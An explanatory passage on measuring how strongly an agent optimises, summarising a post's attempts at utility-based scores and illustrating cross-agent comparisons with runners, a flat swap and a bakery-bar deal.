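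*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a score that uses the strength of preferences as well as their order. One attempt measures utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates how much of the agent's default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one it got. Adding a terrible outcome that could never happen distorts this score too. Another attempt builds on work by John Wentworth that translates utility into bits. The translation is exact, but doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits, so the score still depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The post ends without settling on a satisfactory measure.

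Some comparisons don't need a common scale. If two runners care only about getting the fastest time they can, we can compare their times. We can also ask whether Ivy and Jonas would like to swap flats. If both prefer Jonas's flat, he did better by both their standards. But if each prefers their own flat, or each prefers the other's, we can't tell from this who did better.

Money isn't a reliable scale for comparing how much an outcome matters to people with different goals, even though they use the same currency. Suppose the bakery would pay up to €300 to have the bar's concert cancelled, and the bar would cancel it for €200. Both would gain from a deal at €250. But this doesn't show that the concert matters more to the bakery than to the bar, because €300 may be a small expense for a busy bakery while €200 keeps a struggling bar open for another week.
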